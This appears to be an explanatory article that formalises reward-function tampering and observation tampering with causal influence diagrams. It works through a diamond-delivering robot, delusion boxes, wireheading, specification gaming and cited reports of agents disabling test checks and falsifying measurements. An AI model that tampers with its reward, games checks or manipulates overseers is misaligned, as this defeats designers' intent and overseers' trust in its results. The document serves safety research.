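# Defining reward and observation tampering with causal influence diagrams

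## What are reward tampering, observation tampering and causal influence diagrams?

In reinforcement learning, a program turns what happens into a number, called the reward. An AI system, called the agent, learns to act so that the sum of its rewards is as high as possible. Reward tampering occurs when an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task the designer intended. Causal influence diagrams are graphs of decision problems in which arrows represent cause and effect. Researchers use them to define tampering and to work out when an agent would benefit from it.

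Suppose a robot earns reward for delivering diamonds to a goal area. A camera films the area, and a computer program counts the diamonds in the picture and sends the count to the robot as its reward. The robot can raise its reward by carrying diamonds to the goal area, but it can also do so without delivering any. It can break into the computer and rewrite the program to send a large number whatever the picture shows, which is reward-function tampering. Or it can tape a photograph of diamonds to the camera lens, which is observation tampering, sometimes called reward-input or RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function).

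Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, modelled both kinds of tampering in small grid games about rocks and diamonds. They wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that is now out of date. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which AI agents cheated inside their test environments by disabling checks in the code, leaking the answers or falsifying intermediate measurements.

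### Markov decision processes and the two rewards

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. A transition function $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a reward $R_t$ to the current state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In the simplest of the grid games, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

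Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent, and rewards come from the environment. The modeller chooses how much the state contains. Everitt and colleagues remark that for a robot vacuum cleaner it may be the positions of dirt and furniture, and for an agent acting in the wider world it may be the state of the whole universe. When the state includes that much, the formalism doesn't distinguish the reward computer or the tape on the lens from any other part of the environment.

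An MDP also assumes that the designer can reward states so that earning the most reward means completing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish two rewards. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive from a function that rewarded the task the designer has in mind. They write both as $R(S_t; \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is whatever determines the reward function, such as the program's source code. The observed reward uses $\Theta^R_t$, the function implemented at time $t$, and the intended reward uses $\Theta^R_*$. The implemented function has a time index because the user or the agent can change it.

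An earlier model separated the two rewards at a different point. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers a chess-playing agent with reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A judge looks at the board and gives a true "inner" reward $\check{r}$. The agent receives $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where the function $d_s$ is a feature of the state of the world. Normally $d_s$ leaves the inner reward unchanged, but if the agent has rigged its sensor to report victory, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever reward the judge gives.

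Modeling the camera also requires partial observation. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state instead of the state itself. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is a standard reference. To model observation tampering, Everitt and colleagues also give the reward function an observation $O_t$ in place of the state $S_t$, so it can give reward for diamonds that do not exist. Because a single image may leave out a lot, they allow both the policy and the reward function to depend on the whole history of observations and actions.

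### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another where the first may directly affect the second. The arrows never form a loop. A structural causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it, also gives each variable a function that computes its value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own source of randomness.

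*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the number of clicks. Intervening on a variable, written $do(X = x)$ in Pearl's notation, replaces its function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Setting the user's opinion by intervention therefore changes the clicks, which are downstream, but not the posts. Merely learning the user's opinion, however, would be evidence about which posts the user had read.

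Interventions can also be chained. For example, we can ask how often a user would click on the usual posts if they held the opinions that a different set of posts would have produced. The answer isolates the part of the posts' effect on clicks that comes from changing the user's opinions. The formal test for an incentive to influence a node uses quantities of this kind.

### The causal influence diagram

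A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent what the agent maximises, and round chance nodes represent all other variables. Solid arrows into chance and utility nodes show causal influence. Dotted arrows into decision nodes, called information links, show what information the agent has when it chooses. If no dotted arrow runs from a node to a decision, the policy cannot take that node into account.

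Influence diagrams began as an aid for human decision-makers and were later applied to AI. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with first combining Pearl's causal models with game theory, and lists reward tampering among the safety problems that later versions of the framework have been applied to.

Adding functions and probabilities for every node except the decisions turns a causal influence diagram into a structural causal influence model. The agent supplies the function for the decision node, which is called the policy. Adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions have their usual meaning. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of the utility nodes.

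The robot's problem fits into a diagram with one decision. A round node for what the robot sees at the start sends a dotted arrow to the square node $A$, its action. Solid arrows run from $A$ to three round nodes:

- $D$, the number of diamonds in the goal area
- $P$, the photograph on the lens, if there is one
- $W$, the program running on the reward computer

Arrows from $D$ and $P$ point to $O$, the picture the program receives. Arrows from $O$ and $W$ point to the diamond-shaped node $R$, the observed reward. The action can thus affect the reward along $A \to D \to O \to R$, $A \to P \to O \to R$, or $A \to W \to R$.

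Suppose the robot has time for one action and can deliver one diamond, that the photograph shows four diamonds and hides the real scene, and that the rewritten program always outputs a reward of 10.

| Action | Diamonds in goal area | Diamonds in the picture | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tape up the photograph | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
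| Rewrite the program | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The robot's optimal policy is to rewrite the program. If we intervene to hold $W$ at the original program, rewriting gains the robot nothing, and its best choice is to tape up the photograph. If we also keep the lens clear, the robot delivers the diamond. These interventions identify the nodes through which each action increases the robot's reward.

The diagrams do not supply the last column of the table. The utility node is the observed reward, because that is what the robot maximises, and the diagram as drawn has no node for the intended reward. A modeller can add one, but has to know what to put in it. The diagram also doesn't show which paths to the reward are intended. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter for a wider audience, colours the paths through the state of the world green and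 the paths through the reward function red. Green marks the way they wanted the agent to get its reward. They added the colours themselves rather than calculating them from the graph.

### Reward hacking, reward gaming and reward tampering

The same post uses "reward hacking" as the general term for when an agent seems to have found a better strategy but has actually found a loophole. Reward hacking includes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flawed reward function without changing it, and reward tampering, in which the agent changes the reward function. The post's example of tampering is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. That code could in principle redefine the score.

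Gaming is more common than tampering. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report having collected around 60 examples of unintended solutions. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Neither agent touched the code that computed its reward.

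Papers don't use these terms consistently. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, whereas the 2021 tampering paper says that tampering excludes gaming. Yet the 2021 paper also describes observation tampering as a special variety of gaming, since the reward program is unchanged and only receives misleading input. The photograph on the lens therefore counts as both tampering and gaming. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* uses "reward and measurement tampering" for any optimisation that exploits the feedback channel to produce illusory gains, a definition broad enough to include much gaming as well.

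Some cases are hard to classify even when the definitions are fixed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. One could equally say that the hand altered the relation between the picture and the task, as tape on the lens does, or that it left the camera alone and exploited a bad viewing angle. Krakovna and colleagues also find it hard to classify unexpected solutions. They place flipping the Lego block on a spectrum with Move 37, the pivotal move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

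### Electrodes, self-rewriting programs and the delusion box

The idea goes back to an experiment on rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for a small electric current in certain parts of the brain. *James Olds*, a biographical memoir (Thompson, 1999), quotes Olds's account of a maze experiment. The experimenters kept a rat without food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and the current halfway down the right one. The rat stopped where it received the current and never reached the food. Given a lever that switched on the current, a rat pressed it about once every five seconds. Later work found places in the hypothalamus where rats would press 2,000 times an hour for stimulation.

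The word "wireheading" comes from experiments that put wires in rats' brains, and it refers to any agent that stimulates its own reward directly. Everitt and Hutter use it for a chess agent that modifies its sensors, while the 2021 tampering paper uses it for interference with the reward program or its output. The newer terms "observation tampering" and "reward tampering" distinguish these two cases.

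Programs that can rewrite themselves raise the same problem. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that may change any part of its code, including its utility function, once it has proved that the change would increase its utility. It may replace the utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber also notes in passing that if the task is to endlessly repeat a "pleasure center-activating action", the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering.

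Safeguarding an agent's utility function does not protect its inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) made this point with the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a small program $d$ that the box applies to the incoming observation. A reward-maximising agent can choose a $d$ that always outputs the maximum reward, 1.

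Whether the agent uses the box depends on the probability $p$ it assigns to the box existing. Let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, so the agent starts using the box at the latest when $p > 1/(2-\bar{r})$. If it expects half the maximum reward without the box, being more than two-thirds confident that the box exists is enough. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box as well. They argued that only an agent built to gain knowledge would not keep using it, since it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs it has written itself. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called the box a precise analogy, for reward-maximising agents, to the rat and its wire.

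### The question of intention

Ring and Orseau split each action into a part for the world and a part for the delusion box before their analysis began, so they didn't have to decide which actions counted as delusion. A robot's actions in a room aren't already divided this way, so Everitt and colleagues use the designer's intentions to draw the distinction. Their definition of reward-function tampering refers to the conditions under which the designer meant the reward function to work, and their definition of observation tampering refers to an intended range of variation in the reward function's inputs. They concede that reward-function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", since someone must first interpret part of the environment as the reward function.

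We call a definition of tampering structural if it classifies actions the same way in any two models with the same graph, node types, functions and probabilities, whatever the nodes are called. In the robot's diagram, we can rename $W$ "contract with the buyer" and let the third action replace payment per diamond with a flat fee of 10. Every number in the observed-reward column stays the same, but an employer who built the agent to negotiate contracts would be delighted with this action. A structural definition must classify both the original third action and the renamed one as tampering, or neither. Separating tampering from doing the task requires either some further feature of the causal structure or a statement of what the designer intended.

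## When does a diagram show an incentive to influence a node?

In the robot's diagram, the diamonds, the photograph and the program all lie between the action and the reward. Whether the robot would gain by influencing any one of them depends on the arrows, the functions behind the arrows, and the robot's best policy. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues formalize this kind of gain as an instrumental control incentive and prove that a simple test shows whether a graph allows one.

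### Structural causal influence models

The definition needs a model that fixes everything except the agent's policy. A structural causal influence model does this with four parts:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram itself. Each variable in it has finitely many possible values. The values of utility nodes are real numbers, and no arrows leave these nodes.
- $\mathcal{E}$ contains one exogenous variable $\mathcal{E}^V$ for each node $V$. It stands for whatever affects $V$ but is missing from the diagram.
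- $F$ contains a function $f^V$ for each node except the decision. The function computes $V$ from its parents and $\mathcal{E}^V$.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

The missing function is the agent's policy $\pi$, which computes the decision $D$ from its parents and an exogenous variable that lets the agent randomise. The parents are the agent's observations, and their values form the decision context $\mathrm{pa}$. We write $U$ for the sum of the utility nodes and $\pi^*$ for an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues credit this kind of model to Dawid, who described a "functional influence diagram" in 2002.

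All the randomness is in the exogenous variables. Once we choose a policy and a value $\varepsilon$ for all the exogenous variables, we can compute every other value by following the arrows. We can then keep $\varepsilon$ fixed, change the intervention, and compute what would have happened in the same situation. A table of probabilities for each node would not be enough for this, because it gives only how often each outcome occurs.

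### Nested counterfactuals

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose the lecture is not online, and we want to isolate the effect through attendance. We first work out who would have attended if the lecture had been online. We then work out how the students would do on the test if the lecture stayed offline but exactly those students attended. Any difference from the actual results comes from attendance alone.

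Chained interventions like this are called nested counterfactuals, because the answer to one hypothetical question ("who would have attended?") becomes the intervention in another. In symbols, $A_l$ is attendance under $do(L = l)$, which puts the lecture online, and $T_{A_l}$ is the test result when attendance takes that value but the lecture keeps its actual status.

For a decision $D$, a node $X$ and total utility $U$, the calculation goes as follows:

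1. Take one value $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables.
2. Set the decision to $d$ and compute the resulting value of $X$. Call it $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$.
3. Let the agent follow its own policy again, but hold $X$ at $x$. The resulting utility is $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U_x(\varepsilon)$.

Averaging over $\varepsilon$ gives the expected utility when the alternative decision $d$ acts only through $X$. Pearl calls the difference between this and the agent's ordinary expected utility a natural indirect effect.

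### Value of control

An older concept leaves out the question of what the agent can influence. A node has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how the node behaves:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

Here $g^X$ is a new function that computes $X$ from its existing parents and exogenous variable, and the agent picks it together with its policy. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) called the same idea an "intervention incentive".

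The graphical test for value of control is whether there is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. The path may run through the decision, since changing $X$ can help the agent by giving it better information. Everitt and colleagues therefore delete the information links that an optimal policy can ignore before checking for a path. An observation is ignorable if, given the decision and the other observations, it carries no information about the utilities that the decision affects.

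Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. The same problem arises with the system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The opinions a user held before seeing any posts affect which posts the user clicks on, so those opinions can have positive value of control even though no post can change what the user thought beforehand.

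### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict the possible changes to $X$ to those that the agent's decision could produce. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in a decision context $\mathrm{pa}$ if, for all optimal policies $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

for some decision $d$. The right-hand side is what the agent expects to earn from an optimal policy. On the left, the agent follows the same policy, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. Informally, the incentive exists if it would matter to the agent which decision controlled $X$, with everything else still responding to the decision it actually makes.

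The 2021 paper doesn't write out "for some decision $d$". Carey and colleagues include it in their earlier version, which they call a control incentive. That version requires that for every optimal policy there is a decision context with positive probability and an alternative decision for which the two expectations differ. The context can vary from one optimal policy to another, whereas the 2021 definition fixes the context first.

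The condition must hold for every optimal policy, so a single optimal policy under which no such change to $X$ matters removes the incentive. If every optimal policy changes $X$ but $X$ has no effect on utility, the change is a side effect and there is no incentive on $X$.

### The graphical criterion and its proof

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

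The soundness half of the proof shows that there is never an incentive to influence $X$ without a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. If no such path exists, then either no directed path runs from $D$ to $X$, or none runs from $X$ to a utility node, since we could otherwise join the two.

- If no path runs from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision leaves $X$ as it was, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Holding $X$ at the value it already has changes nothing.
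- If no path runs from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ leaves utility as it was, so $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every $x$.

In both cases $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$. The two expectations are therefore equal whatever the functions, the probabilities and the policy.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model with the incentive whenever the path exists. The decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other node is always 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ is instead held at 0, the value it would have if the decision were 0, the remaining nodes on the path copy this 0 and utility falls to 0. Because changing $X$ in this way changes utility, there is an incentive on $X$.

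A missing path rules out the incentive in every model with that graph, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the function behind an arrow may ignore that input. The criterion is complete, so no test using the graph alone could rule out more nodes. Determining whether a possible incentive actually exists requires the model's functions and probabilities.

The robot's diagram permits an incentive on the diamonds, the photograph, the picture and the program. With the numbers given earlier, the robot's best action is to rewrite the program, which earns 10. If the robot took this action but the program stayed as it would be under delivery, the program would count no diamonds in the picture and the reward would be 0, so there is an incentive on the program. There is none on the diamonds, the photograph or the picture, because the rewritten program outputs 10 whatever it receives.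 If we hold the original program in place, the robot's best action is to tape up the photograph, which earns 4. There is then an incentive on the photograph and the picture, but still none on the diamonds, since the photograph hides them.

Under this criterion, the recommender diagram permits an incentive to change the user's later opinions, because a path runs from the posts through those opinions to the clicks. Posts that stir up strong emotions, for example, might make the user's clicks easier to predict. There can be no such incentive for the user's original opinions, since no path leads to them from the posts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the function or on the overseer's behaviour.

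### An example with two nodes

Even when all the functions are known, an incentive on a node doesn't mean that the agent will change it. Suppose an agent can choose $a$, $b$ or to stay idle, and it observes nothing beforehand. The node $X$ is 1 if the agent chooses $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is 5 if it chooses $b$ and 0 otherwise. Utility is $U = X + Y$, so $a$ earns 1, $b$ earns 5 and staying idle earns 0. The only optimal policy is $b$, which leaves $X$ at 0.

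To test for incentives, we keep the agent's choice at $b$ and give one node the value it would have had under another choice.

| Change | $X$ | $Y$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $X$ as under $a$ | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| $X$ as under idle | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $Y$ as under $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $Y$ as under idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both nodes have an instrumental control incentive, because for each there is a decision that moves utility away from 5. This is expected for $Y$, since the agent chooses $b$ to raise $Y$. The incentive on $X$ is odder, because the agent leaves $X$ at 0, the value it would have if the agent had stayed idle. This incentive exists only because utility would be higher if $X$ could be 1 while $Y$ stayed at 5.

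No available action achieves that combination. Carey and colleagues meant their definition of the incentive to exclude outcomes the agent can't bring about, but it checks each node separately. Some action sets $X$ to 1 and some action sets $Y$ to 5, which is enough to satisfy the definition. The results also don't depend on what $X$ and $Y$ stand for.

### What the agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the outcomes an agent intends as those that give it reason to choose its policy. The definition covers the agent's intentions, not the designer's. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to cause the payment, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the insurance were going to pay out anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would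 still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

For the formal definition, suppose the agent follows a policy $\pi$ and could instead have followed any policy in a reference set $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a node $O$ in a setting $\varepsilon$ (a value of the exogenous variables) under three conditions:

1. There is a set of nodes $\mathbf{Z}$ containing $O$, and for each node in $\mathbf{Z}$ a set of settings in which we guarantee its outcome. The settings for $O$ include $\varepsilon$.
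2. Some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi}}]$. On the right, the agent follows $\hat{\pi}$, but in the chosen settings the nodes in $\mathbf{Z}$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$.
3. No smaller set of nodes or settings satisfies the second condition.

The definition uses sets of nodes because an agent may have several reasons, none of them enough alone. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. She intends all three. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but the third condition excludes it because the three benefits are enough without it. Limiting the settings also excludes lucky outcomes. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the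 recommender gets its watch time, but it doesn't intend that outcome because the user would have "watched" whatever it recommended.

We apply the definition to the agent that chooses $b$. There is no randomness, so we only need to consider one setting. If we guarantee $Y = 5$, choosing $a$ earns 6 and staying idle earns 5. Both are at least as good as $b$, so the agent intends to cause $Y = 5$. If we guarantee $X = 0$, its value under $b$, then $a$ and idling both earn 0, which is less than the 5 that $b$ earns. Adding $Y$ to the set would meet the second condition, but $Y$ suffices alone, so the third condition excludes $X$. The agent also trivially intends to cause $U = 5$, because guaranteeing it makes every action as good as $b$.

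Despite this difference, Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. Each requires a directed path from the decision through the node to utility, and $X$ and $Y$ are both on such paths. The functions are therefore needed to tell the agent's reason for acting from a node it would merely like to control.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this kind of intention additive, because it adds the effects of the chosen policy to a rival policy. Carey also defines a subtractive version, in which the agent keeps its optimal policy but a node takes the value it would have had under a rival policy. The node counts as intended if utility falls at least as low as the rival policy's. In the example, giving $Y$ its value under $a$ lowers utility from 5 to 0, below the 1 that $a$ earns, while giving $X$ its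 value under $a$ raises utility to 6. The subtractive version therefore picks out $Y$, as the additive version does. Comparing $b$ with idling gives the same result.

Carey describes the instrumental control incentive as requiring that such a change lower utility, by any amount. But the formal definition requires only that the expectations differ, so it also counts increases. In the example, the incentive on $X$ exists only because of an increase. If the definition required a decrease, the incentive on $X$ would disappear and the one on $Y$ would remain.

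### Inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a definition of intention that does not require knowing the agent's utility function. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this definition agrees with their original one if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain in utility.

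Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its behaviour when the coin moved. The full definition requires checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin. Ward and colleagues didn't do this, and they consider it infeasible in practice.

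Ward and colleagues also tried the method on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

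Another test shows how this inference can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. But the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. It's hard to write a text prompt that guarantees an outcome without also changing what the model believes or which goal it pursues.

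### What the criterion leaves out

The graphical criterion does not measure how strong an incentive is. In the example, changing $X$ moves utility by at most 1 and changing $Y$ moves it by 5, but the graph does not show this difference. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also note that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. The criterion also assumes that the functions in the model stay fixed when the policy changes, which is false if the mechanisms depend on each other.

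The criterion also requires the modeller to know the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that predict the same distribution of outcomes under every policy, but one omits the arrow for $X$'s real effect on utility. Only the diagram with the arrow shows the incentive on $X$. They expect this to be less of a problem for AI systems than for most subjects of causal modelling, because designers determine many of the causal relationships when they build the agent and its objective.

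Knowing the physical system may not settle which node to mark as the utility, and whether the diagram shows an incentive can depend on that choice. Carey considers an agent that uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to the reward, so an incentive to influence the next state is possible. If we treat only the part that picks actions as the agent, its utility is the estimate, and the next state is not on any path from the action to that utility, so the diagram shows no such incentive. Carey points out that the system's influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to getting reward.

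Proxies cause a similar problem. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one node means little in practice if another node acts as a proxy for it. Suppose we reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, so the user's later opinions no longer affect its utility. If the prediction model has learned from users whose opinions had already shifted, the recommender may still favour posts that shift opinions.

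Carey adds a separate concept for side effects, the impact incentive. A node has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than some chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. If the baseline in the two-node example is idling, the optimal policy moves $Y$ from 0 to 5 and does not change $X$, so only $Y$ has an impact incentive. If the baseline is $a$ instead, both nodes have one.

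### Several decisions and several agents

Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision can represent supervised learning as well as the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process. When a diagram has several decisions, however, the incentive at one may depend on what the agent does at another.

Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. An agent sets the two digits in separate decisions and receives a utility of 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit is 9, the agent has an incentive to control the second, because it determines the utility. There is no such incentive if the first digit is 8, because the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next.

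Carey therefore distinguishes four kinds of incentive, which exist under all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy, optimal or not. Each condition implies the next. The incentive to influence the second digit exists under all optimal policies but not under all policies. We can still apply the single-decision criterion by replacing every decision except the one under study with a chance node and looking for a directed path from that decision through the node of interest to a utility node. If there is no such path, none of the four incentives exists.

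With several agents, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others, so game theorists look for equilibria, in which each agent does as well as it can given what the others do. Koller and Milch gave graphical criteria for when one decision strategically relies on another, meaning that changing the policy at the second can make a previously optimal rule at the first suboptimal. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, from May 2026, applies the same logic to structural causal influence models, treating them as a simpler subclass of multi-agent models. For example, the lock's second digit relies on the first. Always setting the second digit to 3 is optimal if the first is 8, because then no second digit helps, but it is not optimal if the first is 9.

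When two agents move at the same time and each one's utility depends on both decisions, neither decision can be solved first because each relies on the other. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses multi-agent influence diagrams for such cases but objects that the analysis scales exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It also criticises single-agent models for assuming that other agents' decisions don't affect an agent's utility, even though deployed AI systems interact with people and with each other.

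## How is tampering with the reward function defined?

The incentive test can show that an agent would gain by influencing its reward function, but not every such influence is tampering. Designers often need to correct a reward function, and an agent may help them. Everitt and colleagues therefore define reward-function tampering as influencing the implemented reward function by breaking the conditions under which the designer expected it to match the intended one. To state this formally, they extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function can change while the agent acts.

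### A reward function that can change

As introduced earlier, the observed reward depends on the implemented reward parameter $\Theta^R_t$, and the intended reward on the intended parameter $\Theta^R_*$:

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$$

Both equations use the same rule $R$ for turning a state and a parameter into a number, so the two rewards can differ only if the parameters do. The implemented parameter can change from one time step to the next. How likely each new value is depends on the parameter's current value, the intended parameter, the state and the agent's action.

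The next parameter depends on the current one because a program normally stays the same until someone edits it. It depends on $\Theta^R_*$ because a user who edits the program has the intended reward function in mind. It also depends on the state, because the user may be near the computer or far from it, and on the action, because the agent may edit the program or stop the user from editing it.

Everitt and colleagues make four simplifying assumptions:

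- The implemented reward function is private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the state. This excludes an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.
- Both reward functions are state-based. They score the state of the world and cannot give reward for the setting of the parameter itself.
- The implemented reward function carries no information about how the world works. In reality, a user's reaction to a changed reward function might teach the agent something useful.
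- Some reward function is always running. A robot that smashes the reward computer is outside the model unless the modeller decides what reward a smashed computer gives.

Under these assumptions, the agent has little reason to influence the reward function except to change how it scores states.

### The intended conditions

A designer may implement a rough reward function and plan to correct it later. They expect the implemented function to come to match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold. Everitt and colleagues represent these intended conditions as a subset of all state-action pairs, which we can call $C$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ respects the conditions if $(s, a)$ is in $C$ and violates them otherwise.

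Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A power surge that scrambles the reward program may violate the conditions, but the agent hasn't tampered because it didn't cause the surge. If the agent fetches the user, who then fixes a bug, the agent has influenced the reward function but hasn't tampered with it, because it violated no condition. An agent that exploits an unfixed bug in the program while respecting the conditions is gaming the reward function, not tampering with it.

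The definition does not include the agent's motive. An agent that bumps into the keyboard on its way to a diamond and changes the program has influenced the reward function and violated a condition. The test from the previous section separately addresses whether the agent had an incentive to change the program.

The conditions are represented as state-action pairs, each of which describes a single moment. But a designer's expectation may concern events over time, for example that an engineer inspects the program every day. To express this as a set of pairs, the modeller has to include the time since the last inspection in the state.

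### Rocks and diamonds with reward parameters

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition by adding three tiles to the grid game about rocks and diamonds. One tile is the user, and the other two hold the reward parameters $\Theta^R_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta^R_{\text{rock}}$. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

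Each parameter is either −1 or +1, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. When the agent visits the user's tile, the parameters return to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with these values reversed, so the initial reward function rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Under the intended conditions, the agent does not walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

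Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and one rock. The table shows the reward per step once the agent has finished moving them.

| What the agent does | $\Theta^R_{\text{diamond}}$ | $\Theta^R_{\text{rock}}$ | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user, delivers the rock | −1 | +1 | Rock | 1 | −1 |
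| Walks around the user, flips the diamond parameter, delivers both | +1 | +1 | Diamond and rock | 2 | 0 |

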